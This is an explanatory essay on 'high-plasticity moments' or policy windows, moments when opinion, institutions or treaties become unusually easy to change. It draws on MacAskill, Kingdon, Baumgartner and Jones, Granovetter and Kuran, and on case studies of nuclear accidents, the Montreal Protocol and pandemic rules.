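# High-plasticity moments: warning shots, constitutional moments and how to prepare for them

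## What is a high-plasticity moment?

A high-plasticity moment is a limited period when public opinion, an institution or an international arrangement is much easier to change than usual. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, gives two examples. In one, several states jointly write something like a new declaration of human rights. In the other, an event acts as a "warning shot", and things that are normally hard to change, such as what the public cares about or how a major institution works, become very malleable for a (perhaps short) while. She suggests that people might be able to predict some of these moments and what will matter in them, and so prepare.

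The two examples call for rather different preparation. States that convene to write a declaration know the date in advance, so each delegation can arrive with a draft, whereas nobody knows when a warning shot will come or exactly what it will be a warning of. Both are high-plasticity moments, usually called *windows* for short, and the event or development that opens a window is its *catalyst*. One kind of window is the political scientist John Kingdon's "policy window", in which new law or policy can pass.

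### Plasticity and stakes

Plasticity here means how much an outcome changes for a given amount of effort, regardless of how much the outcome matters. A village council might rewrite its rules of procedure in an afternoon, with hardly anyone better or worse off as a result. A clause in a nuclear arms treaty matters enormously, but ten years of diplomacy may not change it.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, supply notation that keeps the two apart. Let W be the work that people put into a problem, X their progress on it, and EV the expected value of the world as a whole. Then the value of a little more work is

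dEV/dW = dEV/dX × dX/dW

The factor dEV/dX is importance: how much good a bit of progress does. The factor dX/dW is how much progress a bit of work produces, which is plasticity in the sense used here. (The paper has no special word for it and splits it into tractability and neglectedness.) A window is a period in which dX/dW is temporarily high. A war can raise the stakes of every decision a government makes while leaving most of its institutions as hard to change as before. The two factors are easy to confuse because a crisis feels momentous, and so seems like a time when anything could change.

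The US Constitution in recent decades is an example of low plasticity. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Members of Congress proposed 2,100 amendments between 1980 and 2000, according to a count by the historian Jill Lepore reported in Kirkus Reviews. Only one amendment has been added in the past fifty years.

Opinion, institutions and international arrangements can also become easier to change independently of each other. The philosopher William MacAskill mentions a case of each in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Will MacAskill*. His example for opinion is the gay rights movement, a very fast moral change by historical standards, which went ahead in the United States without a constitutional amendment. For institutions, he points to the founding of the Christian church and the American republic. His international example is the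 ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. States agreed to that ban without first rewriting their constitutions or changing their citizens' morality. A claim that there is a window for change is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what has become easier to change. For example, a group with a finished bill gains little from a swing in opinion if the legislature is deadlocked.

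### Precision and reach

Vaintrob's examples come from a note about a more general problem, which is that anyone who wants to affect the future has to trade precision against reach. Precision means getting the intended effect, and reach means affecting a great deal or affecting things far ahead. People can probably achieve something specific and nearby, but if they aim for something large and distant, they have much less idea what will result. Starting a social movement, for example, extends a person's reach, but the movement may get sidetracked and its ideas may become vague or change as they spread.

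Benjamin Franklin's bequest shows the trade-off over two centuries. MacAskill tells Patel that Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to help blacksmiths' apprentices, with part of each fund to be released after a century and the rest after two. By 2000 that purpose made little sense. MacAskill thinks Franklin should have left the money for the prosperity of the two cities. Patel reasonably replies that a broad purpose lets unimaginative or malicious trustees spend the money on things the founder would have hated. MacAskill accepts that the answer depends on the founder's values. If Franklin cared only about apprentices, he was right to say so. MacAskill prefers a broad purpose partly because he expects people in the future to be smarter and more capable.

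Vaintrob thinks some features of the world ease the trade-off between precision and reach, because effort made through them can have distant effects without fading or being distorted. Long-lived institutions are one example, and high-plasticity moments may be another. In such a moment, the target can be near and concrete, such as a paragraph in a draft that delegates will vote on next month. People can learn who the delegates are, what they object to and which wording they would accept, so they can act fairly precisely. If the text then governs conduct for fifty years, their effort also has a long reach. In her terms, the best places to act are close enough to predict and causally upstream of a lot that matters.

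She acknowledges that all such channels leak. A window also attracts everyone else who wants something, which could make the result harder to control than in a quiet year. The argument also depends on the text lasting. If the next government can undo it as easily as this one adopted it, a window offers precision but no reach.

### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives a reason to expect that some things do last. Norms and institutions are often easy to shape when they are new and hard to shape later, a pattern the book calls "early plasticity, later rigidity". Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes the book's central image of history as molten glass, which people can now blow into many shapes and which may at some point cool and set. MacAskill applies the pattern to whole societies too, and thinks the present era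 is a plastic one. An era is much longer than a window of weeks or years, and evidence that one is plastic is not necessarily evidence that the other is.

His standard example is again the US Constitution, which was written in 116 days and amended eleven times in its first six years. It has been amended only once in the last half-century, so it seems to have become much harder to change.

An institution that has become rigid can become plastic again. Americans have amended the Constitution only 17 times since the Bill of Rights (the first ten amendments), as The Irish Times (2025) observes, and it has typically taken a national crisis. The most significant of those amendments followed the Civil War, some seventy years after the founding. A strict version of "early plasticity, later rigidity" can't account for this, which matters to anyone waiting for a window, since most institutions that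 people want to change are old. The formal threshold for amendment was the same in years with many amendments and years with none, so the rule alone can't explain the difference. Lepore (2026), in *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?*, argues that the framers meant the text to change and traces how the roadblocks emerged later. The Irish Times puts more of the blame on difficulties that the framers built in from the start.

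Selection bias is also a problem, because people remember the foundings whose results endured. MacAskill tells Patel that the 200 biggest companies have a half-life of only ten years, whereas the University of Oxford is about 800 years old. Both kinds of institution were presumably malleable when they began. Early malleability is therefore not enough to make an institution rigid later.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes that could lock values in, meaning make them very hard to change. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and forbid deviation, or decentralised competition in a stable universe could gradually make the "fittest" values the most common. Early choices matter a great deal in a takeover, because everything depends on who takes over and what they want. Under competition, the same values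 may win whatever anyone chose early on, in which case the window made no difference even though the result is permanent.

Schliesser calls three of MacAskill's claims contentious: that society is currently plastic, that people can shape future values, and that history contains a pattern of early plasticity followed by rigidity. MacAskill's later position is hedged. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of that variance in place. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by advanced AI as one possible mechanism for setting that trajectory.

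None of this is a reason to lock in one's own values during a high-plasticity moment. MacAskill points out that a legal right to slavery was once a proposed amendment to the US Constitution, and it would have been horrific if it had lasted. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads the book as advising us to keep society open to change because later generations will probably know better. Someone who takes that seriously would use a high-plasticity moment to establish review dates and amendment procedures, and would be more cautious about permanent rules.

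### Significance, persistence, contingency

To judge what an event is worth over the long run, MacAskill uses three factors, which MacAskill and colleagues define formally. Take some feature of the world, such as a law. Let V be the total value it contributes and T the time it lasts, given the event. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

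- Significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value per unit of added time
- Persistence = T, how long the feature lasts
- Contingency = ΔT / T, the share of that time which depends on the event

The product of significance, persistence and contingency is ΔV, the value the event adds. In the paper's example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It exists in all four periods with the event, but would exist only in the second and third without it. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 9/2 (the 9 units from the first and last periods, spread over two periods), so ΔV is 9.

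Contingency is the factor people most often forget. Norman Borlaug, the agronomist of the Green Revolution, sometimes gets credit for saving a billion lives. In the Patel interview, MacAskill guesses that the number is tens of millions, because others would have made similar advances shortly afterwards. Likewise, someone who drafts a clause during a high-plasticity moment adds little if every other plausible drafter would have written the same one.

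These definitions fit awkwardly with a common kind of success in a window. Suppose a conference is going to adopt a treaty whatever anyone does, and the treaty will last 50 years. A well-prepared delegation gets a better inspection clause into it, so that it yields 3 units of value a year where it would have yielded 2. The delegation hasn't changed how long the treaty lasts, so ΔT is zero, contingency comes out as zero, and significance involves dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues say that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event mainly adds time, and they sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. Now significance is 3, persistence is 50 and contingency is 50/150, or one third. The product is 50 units, which is right. (Treating the inspection clause as the feature, in place of the whole treaty, also works.)

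These formulas don't include effort. They help estimate importance, dEV/dX, but a person deciding whether the trip was worthwhile would still need to know how easy the treaty text was to change.

### Related terms

Several neighbouring terms overlap with "window", and writers often use them loosely.

| Term | Event or period | Meaning | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focusing event | Event | Sudden, harmful and widely noticed; draws attention to a problem | A dam failure that kills people downstream |
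| Warning shot | Event | Falls short of the feared catastrophe, reveals the danger of it and could prompt prevention | A small outbreak of a new virus that hospitals contain |
| Near miss | Event | Could have caused serious harm and, by luck or design, did not | Submarine B-59, October 1962 |
| Critical juncture | Period | Choices have a raised chance of setting institutions on a lasting path | The drafting of the US Constitution |
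| Constitutional moment | Period | A political community renegotiates its basic rules | The years after the American Civil War |

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman gives "constitutional moment" a stricter meaning than the one in the table.

An event can fit one of these descriptions without opening a window for change. Vaintrob recounts an example in *Lizka's Quick takes* (2021), her thread of short posts. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US forces dropped depth charges near B-59, a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. Two of its senior officers thought a war had begun and wanted to fire a 10-kiloton nuclear torpedo. They didn't need Moscow's confirmation, but they did need the agreement of a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Apparently, every other submarine in the flotilla required only two officers to agree. This was a very near miss, but the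 outside world learned about the torpedo only decades later, so the episode could not serve as a public warning shot in 1962. For an event to do that, people have to know about it and see which larger danger it points to.

### What the case for preparing assumes

The argument for preparing depends on three claims: that windows occur, that what people settle in them lasts, and that preparation changes what they settle. If any one of them is close to false, preparation will achieve very little, even if the other two are entirely true.

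American constitutional history gives some support to the claim that windows occur, since amendments have come in bursts separated by long gaps under the same amendment rule. It also supports the claim that changes made in those windows last, but only for the US Constitution, which is unusually durable.

It does little to support the claim about preparation, because we can't know what people would have settled on without the prepared draft. Vaintrob suspects that the leaders of revolutions and other broad movements are often "leading the parade" more than directing it. A quick check she made with an AI model suggested that the original leaders of successful revolutions held power for at least five years in only five to seven of 29 cases, and rarely achieved their stated political goals. An AI model's tally is weak evidence, and leading a revolution is different from drafting a clause. Still,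 if the pattern is real, being early, organised and on the winning side is often not enough to determine the outcome of a high-plasticity moment.

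## Why do opinions and institutions hold steady for years and then shift quickly?

The amendment rule can't explain why changes to the US Constitution come in bursts, so something else must hold change back for a time and then allow it. Social scientists have proposed at least four explanations. John Kingdon argues that finished proposals go unused until a problem and a political opening occur together. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a government can attend to only a few issues at once. The sociologist Mark Granovetter thinks people wait for one another before they act, and the economist Timur Kuran thinks people hide their views. All four could be right, and none requires many people to change their minds at the same time.

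### Problems, proposals and politics

In 1984 Kingdon described US federal policymaking as three streams that run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, people try to convince others that a condition, such as an accident rate or a rising cost, is a problem the government must deal with. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists work on proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

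Attention can jump to a new problem within days, but policy proposals develop slowly. Kingdon described a "policy primeval soup" in which specialists criticise ideas, alter them and get used to them, a process he called "softening up". A minister who has just discovered a problem therefore rarely has time to commission a new solution, and usually adopts one that already exists.

Suppose an engineer in a transport ministry wants trains to brake automatically when they pass a red signal. She spends six years working out the costs and drops the features that the rail companies say they can't afford. Ministers are busy with other things, so nothing happens. Then two trains collide, and for a few weeks the railways are the minister's biggest problem. The governing party happens to have just won an election and isn't afraid of the rail companies. The engineer presents automatic brakes as the answer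 to the collision, and the minister adopts them.

Kingdon calls this joining of the streams "coupling". The engineer is a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time, energy and resources into a proposal before there is demand for it. If her plan had still been a sketch, or if the party had needed the rail companies' support, the window would have closed with nothing done. Most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

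The engineer had her solution before the problem arose. If the ministry had been worried about inexperienced drivers instead, she could have proposed the same brakes. So the policy a government adopts in a window depends heavily on which proposals are already finished, and it may not be what someone starting from the problem would have designed.

### Limited attention and the shape of budgets

Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, named after an idea in evolutionary biology, starts from the fact that a government can deal with only a few issues at a time. It leaves the rest to routine, which mostly means last year's policy with small adjustments. Meanwhile circumstances keep changing, so the policy fits them less and less well. Officials may notice this early, but a correction has to get past committees, vetoes and people who benefit from things as they are, obstacles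 known as institutional friction. Eventually the mismatch becomes so urgent that attention concentrates on it and a correction gets through. The correction is large because the errors have been accumulating.

American old-age insurance is an example. The programme covered only 6 per cent of the elderly in 1940, and President Truman urged reform for years. The law he signed in August 1950 raised benefits by 77 per cent and extended coverage to many more people.

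One case proves little, so political scientists turned to budgets, which give a number for every area of government every year. They calculate the yearly percentage change in each spending category, pool the changes from many categories and years, and plot them in a histogram. If each change were the sum of many small, independent influences, the histogram would look roughly like a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few large ones. If friction holds change back until it comes in bursts, most changes should be tiny and a few very large, with few moderate ones.

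*Explaining Punctuations* presents a histogram of changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2009. It has a high central peak, extremely wide tails and few mid-range changes, or "shoulders", on either side of the peak. This shape is called leptokurtic. The wide tails mean that extreme changes are much more common than in a bell curve with the same spread. Two departments can both nearly double their budgets in twenty years, one by growing 3.4 per cent every year and the other by growing 1 per cent in nineteen years and 60 per cent in one. Real budgets follow the second pattern more often than they would if changes followed a bell curve.

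Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same pattern in many Western democracies, under presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government. Budget changes fit a power function, in which the frequency of a change falls by a constant factor each time its size doubles. In a bell curve, the frequency falls faster and faster, so very large changes practically never happen. Increases were more punctuated than decreases, and local governments were less punctuated than national ones. Jones and colleagues attributed the general shape to how people and organisations process information, and the differences between countries to formal institutions. Formal institutions can't explain everything, though, because Denmark and the United States have very different ones but similar overall distributions, and spending on a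 given subject tends to behave alike in both countries.

The word "law" in the title may have been premature. A power function is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, but other distributions can look nearly straight too, so the line alone is not enough to identify the function. poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 paper by Matthias Fatke, Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones himself that urges caution about this inference. Their warning concerns the exact formula. Budgets can have fat tails without following a power function, so the case for bursts still holds.

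The cause of the bursts is harder to establish. Wars and recessions vary greatly in size, so even a government that responded promptly to everything might have fat-tailed budget changes. A tiny programme can also double its spending almost unnoticed. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* acknowledges that the move from policy histories to whole distributions had important drawbacks as well as benefits. Researchers can now cover an entire budget and compare countries, but a histogram doesn't show when or why spending changed. Other records of American politics provide some further support for friction. They also have fat tails, though thinner ones than budgets, as one would expect if spending decisions have passed more obstacles because they come at the end of the process. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Western democracies.

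### People who wait for one another

Crowds can also wait for hours and then act all at once, even though they have no committees or vetoes. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains this by modeling choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. It reflects everything that makes joining attractive or dangerous to them, so two people with the same threshold may have different politics.

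In his main example, 100 people are in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one participant. The instigator still breaks the window, but the two people with threshold 2 see only one rioter and don't join, and everyone else would need to see even more rioters before joining. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone madman watched by respectable citizens in the second.

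The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applies it to a more ordinary crowd of 100, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As long as the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that value, nearly all of them do. Nothing of any sociological interest happens at 12.2, so anyone looking for the cause of the riot in the crowd's attitudes would find nothing to explain it.

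Chance alone can produce the same contrast. Suppose 1 per cent of a city's residents have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37 per cent of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so there is no instigator. Another 14 per cent have one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent. So about half the time nobody riots or only one person does, even though the city's residents haven't changed. A historian who compares a catalyst that led to upheaval with a similar one that didn't may therefore be looking for a difference that doesn't exist.

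Friendships also affect whether a riot spreads. Granovetter's collaborator simulated crowds in which people give extra weight to what their friends do. The 100-person riot usually shrank to a single rioter, and the one-person riot rarely grew past five or ten people. At least for these two crowds, inaction is much more robust than mass action, which fits the long quiet periods that all these theories are meant to explain.

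Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depend on a woman's characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were worse than those from standard methods when his equations explained less than half the variance in thresholds, but far better when they explained more, and many were then nearly perfect. However, he could not have measured some of the characteristics before the period began, so the test wasn't a true forecast.

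### People who hide what they think

Granovetter mentions that people may keep their choices secret, so others never learn that enough people agree with them. Kuran (1989) builds a theory of revolution on this idea in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person privately holds.

In his model, 0 stands for the government's position and 1 for the opposition's. A person with private view x who publicly takes position y gets

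V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is reputation, the rewards and punishments for backing a side. The more backers a side has, the better they do. N is integrity, which is greatest when x and y are the same and falls as they diverge. The model leaves out any benefit from changing the government because one person has negligible influence on that. So someone who detests the government will still support it in public as long as the opposition looks weak enough. When the opposition starts to look stronger, the people who detest the government most switch first. This strengthens the opposition further, and people with milder objections follow. The result is Granovetter's cascade, but the model also explains where the thresholds come from and why nobody can see them.

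Kuran also defines a society's revolutionary potential. He takes the shift in public support that a revolution would bring, subtracts the jump in the opposition's expected support needed to trigger it, and divides the result by the largest shift possible. Two countries where nobody publicly opposes the government would look equally calm but could have very different potentials. In one, a cascade would begin only if people expected the opposition to have over 50 per cent support, and it would end at 80 per cent, giving a potential of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the other, an expectation of just over 20 per cent would be enough and the cascade would end at 100 per cent, giving a potential of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

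In this model, growing private discontent can make a revolution possible but can't start one by itself. A change in expectations can start one if the conditions are already there. A change in what the two sides can offer their supporters can both make a revolution possible and start it. Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960, which counts against theories in which misery leads directly to revolt.

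His main evidence is that revolutions have surprised both their leaders and outside observers. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out. Speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia.

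These stories are also consistent with mechanisms other than Kuran's. Granovetter's crowd would surprise observers even if everyone in it spoke frankly about politics, because few people know their neighbours' exact thresholds. Kuran also chose to study only revolutions that nobody anticipated, so the fact that they were unanticipated isn't independent support for his theory. Evidence about private views would be better, but people living under a dictatorship have strong reasons to lie to pollsters.

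The German social scientists Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern think that East Germans joined the 1989 protests because they overestimated the chance of success. Kuran, by contrast, thinks people stay at home because the opposition looks weaker than it is. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, reviewing Opp, Voss and Gern's book, calls its survey data inadequate and thinks they overlook better theories, so their account doesn't refute Kuran's.

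In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Kuran extends his theory to the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. The theory fits the Arab Spring well but the two votes less well, because they were secret ballots, and his 1989 paper defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Preference falsification might explain why forecasters got the results wrong, but voters didn't need to see others openly share their views before voting.

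### What loosens constraints and what determines the result

Granovetter and Kuran say little about what people build after a cascade. Hillel Soifer's *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (2010) helps here by separating *permissive conditions*, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from *productive conditions*, which determine the result once the constraints are loose. The period counts as a critical juncture only if something also reinforces the result after the constraints tighten again.

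In the railway example, the collision and the election were permissive conditions. They made it possible to regulate the rail companies, but they didn't make automatic brakes more likely than slower trains or longer rest breaks for drivers. The engineer's finished plan was the productive condition. It would have stayed in her drawer without the collision, but if she hadn't written it, the minister might have ordered an inquiry and done nothing more.

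A single event can both make a change possible and help bring it about. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* distinguishes an event's enabling properties, without which the outcome would not occur, from its generative properties, which actively produce the outcome. If an army loses a war and the victors write the country's new constitution, the defeat removes the old rulers and also largely determines what replaces them. A group that has prepared its own draft constitution may then find the result already settled.

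Sorted this way, most of the theories in this section are about permissive conditions. Granovetter and Kuran explain how people come to act together, and Baumgartner and Jones explain why policy moves in bursts, but a burst could go in any of several directions. Only Kingdon gives finished proposals a central role, so the case for drafting them in advance depends heavily on his theory.

### Can Kingdon's scheme be refuted?

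That is a problem, because his scheme fits almost any outcome. If a reform passed, there was presumably a problem, a proposal and sufficiently favourable politics, so a researcher can say the streams joined, and if it failed, that one of them wasn't ready. A researcher who decides whether the streams were ready after learning what happened will never find a counterexample.

Other theories in this section are easier to prove wrong. If budget changes had followed a bell curve, that would have counted against Baumgartner and Jones's theory. Granovetter accepts that his model in effect fails wherever most thresholds are 0 or 100 per cent, because people there aren't responding to one another.

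In 2016 Michael Jones (a different Jones from Baumgartner's co-author) and colleagues published a meta-review of studies using Kingdon's approach. Such reviews have found hundreds of peer-reviewed applications. This suggests that the approach is popular and that researchers find its vocabulary useful in many settings, but applying a scheme to a case isn't the same as testing it. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that most empirical applications engage only superficially with broader policy theory, which they attribute largely to the approach's intuitive appeal and low "barrier to entry". Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, calls the approach one of policy scholarship's biggest successes but says this success has "shaky foundations".

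Kingdon's scheme as a whole is better understood as a list of things to look for, but some of its individual claims can be tested. If laws passed after crises usually contained ideas that nobody had proposed beforehand, he would be wrong that proposals develop slowly while attention shifts quickly. It would also count against him if, in comparable windows, long-prepared proposals passed no more often than improvised ones. To test these claims, researchers would have to record which proposals were ready before each window opened and include windows in which nothing passed, so case studies of successful reforms aren't enough.

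### What the theories imply for preparation

If Kingdon is right, preparation is very valuable when a window opens, because a minister's attention won't last through six years of costings. Its average value is less clear, because his account doesn't guarantee that a window will open for any particular proposal. Most windows also close unused, so many well-made plans will never get a chance.

Baumgartner and Jones's theory gives a reason to prepare something ambitious. Budgets contain surprisingly few moderate changes, so a group whose only plan is a moderate adjustment may find that the government either ignores the issue or wants to go much further. The theory also gives a reason to reduce friction beforehand. If officials must review a rule every three years, they can correct it in small steps before its errors grow so large that only a crisis will get them fixed.

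When people have thresholds, the same recruiting effort can have very different effects. In Granovetter's second crowd, only one person riots, but recruiting one more who is willing to go second would lead everybody to join. In a crowd with one instigator where everyone else's threshold is above 50, recruiting ten such people produces only eleven rioters. Organisers usually can't tell which crowd they are in. They could ask for conditional pledges, in which workers promise to strike if, say, 500 colleagues also sign, since the signatures would show workers' thresholds before anyone takes a risk.

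Kuran gives little hope of predicting when a revolution will come, since even Khomeini misjudged the timing of Iran's. Being organised may still matter, because Kuran's model requires a core of opposition around which a movement can form, and he describes leaders as unusually good at detecting and exposing a regime's weakness. He also suggests that revealing how many people hide their views could start a cascade where conditions are ripe. An anonymous survey might reveal this, although it might instead show that most people are content with their government.

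## When have disasters and near misses led to lasting rules?

Kingdon thought that a crisis mostly helps proposals that are already finished. Disasters are a good test of this because it is fairly easy to find out what was in place before each one and what governments adopted afterwards. Nuclear power alone has had three famous accidents, and governments responded to them in very different ways.

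### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, further equipment failures and operator mistakes turned a cooling malfunction into a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. Ben Norman, writing in The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, thinks the perceived danger changed American policy more than the actual harm did. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

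President Carter set up a commission, and after its report the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the nuclear industry founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants and shares performance figures among its members, so the managers of a badly run plant are under pressure from their peers as well as the regulator.

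Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but there was no push for a treaty. Norman's explanation is that the accident had harmed no other country and had exposed failings that American regulators could fix by themselves. The obvious forum for a treaty would have been the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and both promotes peaceful nuclear energy and tries to limit its military use (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The agency reassessed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending review teams to countries that invited them.

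After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, radioactive material spread across much of Europe, and the Soviet authorities at first told nobody. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. At the time, no treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours about such a release. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions through the IAEA, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

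Norman doubts that they could have done this nearly as fast without the IAEA. The Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months even with an unusually fast procedure, and negotiators spent nine years on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference convened by its Cold War opponents. The agency's staff knew both nuclear engineering and treaty drafting. The drafters also had texts to work from, much as Kingdon would predict, because the agency had issued voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents across borders in 1985.

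Governments acted quickly partly because they were giving up little. A duty to report an accident is much less intrusive than a duty to run reactors in a certain way, and governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994. In 1989 the world's plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's system of peer reviews. Three Mile Island therefore did influence international practice, but only ten years later and after a much worse accident elsewhere.

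The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but this time governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Norman gives Fukushima a single clause, though it is one of the harder cases for the view that a severe accident plus a competent institution will produce a treaty. The IAEA was still there, and everyone knew which reactors were responsible. Perhaps it mattered that much of the fallout went out over the Pacific, or that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most embarrassing gap. Both explanations are plausible, but they are also easy to think of after the fact.

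### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty has led them to phase out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

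Norman argues that the ozone hole had this effect only because nearly everything else was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had a negotiating framework, and its head, Mostafa Tolba, was good at brokering compromises. The chemical company DuPont had alternatives to CFCs and so had come to favour regulation. US Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science and helped persuade an administration that generally disliked regulation.

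The dates support him on the framework. Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before the discovery of the ozone hole was published. The discovery therefore can't have started the negotiations, although it may well have sped them up and made the result stricter. The protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's hypothesis.

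Not all the tools Norman lists were ready, however. Governments created the fund to help developing countries comply only in 1990. The treaty used what he calls a "start-and-strengthen" design, with modest initial controls that the parties could tighten later. The negotiators in Montreal had a partial solution to ozone depletion that was good enough to sign and easy to improve, which takes less preparation than a complete one.

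The ozone case also bears on how much of a crisis it takes to get new rules. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) calls it a harsh truth that major change in global institutions requires crisis. He says the IAEA grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though it took twelve years to form. He allows that swift action is sometimes possible, as with the Montreal Protocol, but notes that action on climate change has been difficult even though the scientific consensus is fairly clear. Governments have also agreed on treaties before anything had gone badly wrong. Norman mentions the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty as examples.

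### From SARS to an unfinished pandemic agreement

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread internationally in 2003, and health authorities contained it within four months. In 2005 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) thoroughly revised the International Health Regulations, the main global rules on reporting and controlling outbreaks. This looks like a simple case of a warning followed by a reform, and Norman describes it that way.

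Member states had asked for the revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, long before the SARS outbreak (Hardiman 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). By then the rules applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler 2006) lists the restriction of surveillance to information from governments among the rules' main weaknesses. As part of the revision, WHO set up a network of institutions to detect and respond to outbreaks. David Heymann of Chatham House says in his talk in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* that the network proved useful against SARS and that WHO stepped up work on the revision the year after.

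SARS helped finish a reform that had been under way for eight years. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a review of the decade after the outbreak, credits SARS with adding urgency. Looking only at the period from 2003 to 2005 would greatly exaggerate what governments can do in two years. The new regulations were also legally binding, and WHO's constitution makes such regulations unusually easy to bring into force because they apply automatically to every state that doesn't object before a deadline.

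The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa led to much less. Critics said WHO had declared an international emergency far too late, and experts called for better coordination, but governments adopted no new binding agreement.

After COVID-19, governments tried to amend the International Health Regulations and to write a new treaty. The United States proposed a package of amendments in January 2022, other countries added their own, and the total soon exceeded 300. In June 2024 member states adopted a much smaller set, which created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, but eleven states rejected them, seven because they needed parliamentary approval first.

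The treaty has been slower. Member states set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and had a text in April 2025, after 13 formal rounds of talks (IISD, 2025). A committee approved it the following month by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*), and the full assembly adopted it the next day. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly by video that his country would not participate (UN Geneva, 2025).

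Countries can't sign the adopted agreement until the assembly also adopts an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it, as PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains. Negotiators had postponed the annex, which was the hardest part. It is meant to settle how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what vaccines, tests and treatments they receive in return.

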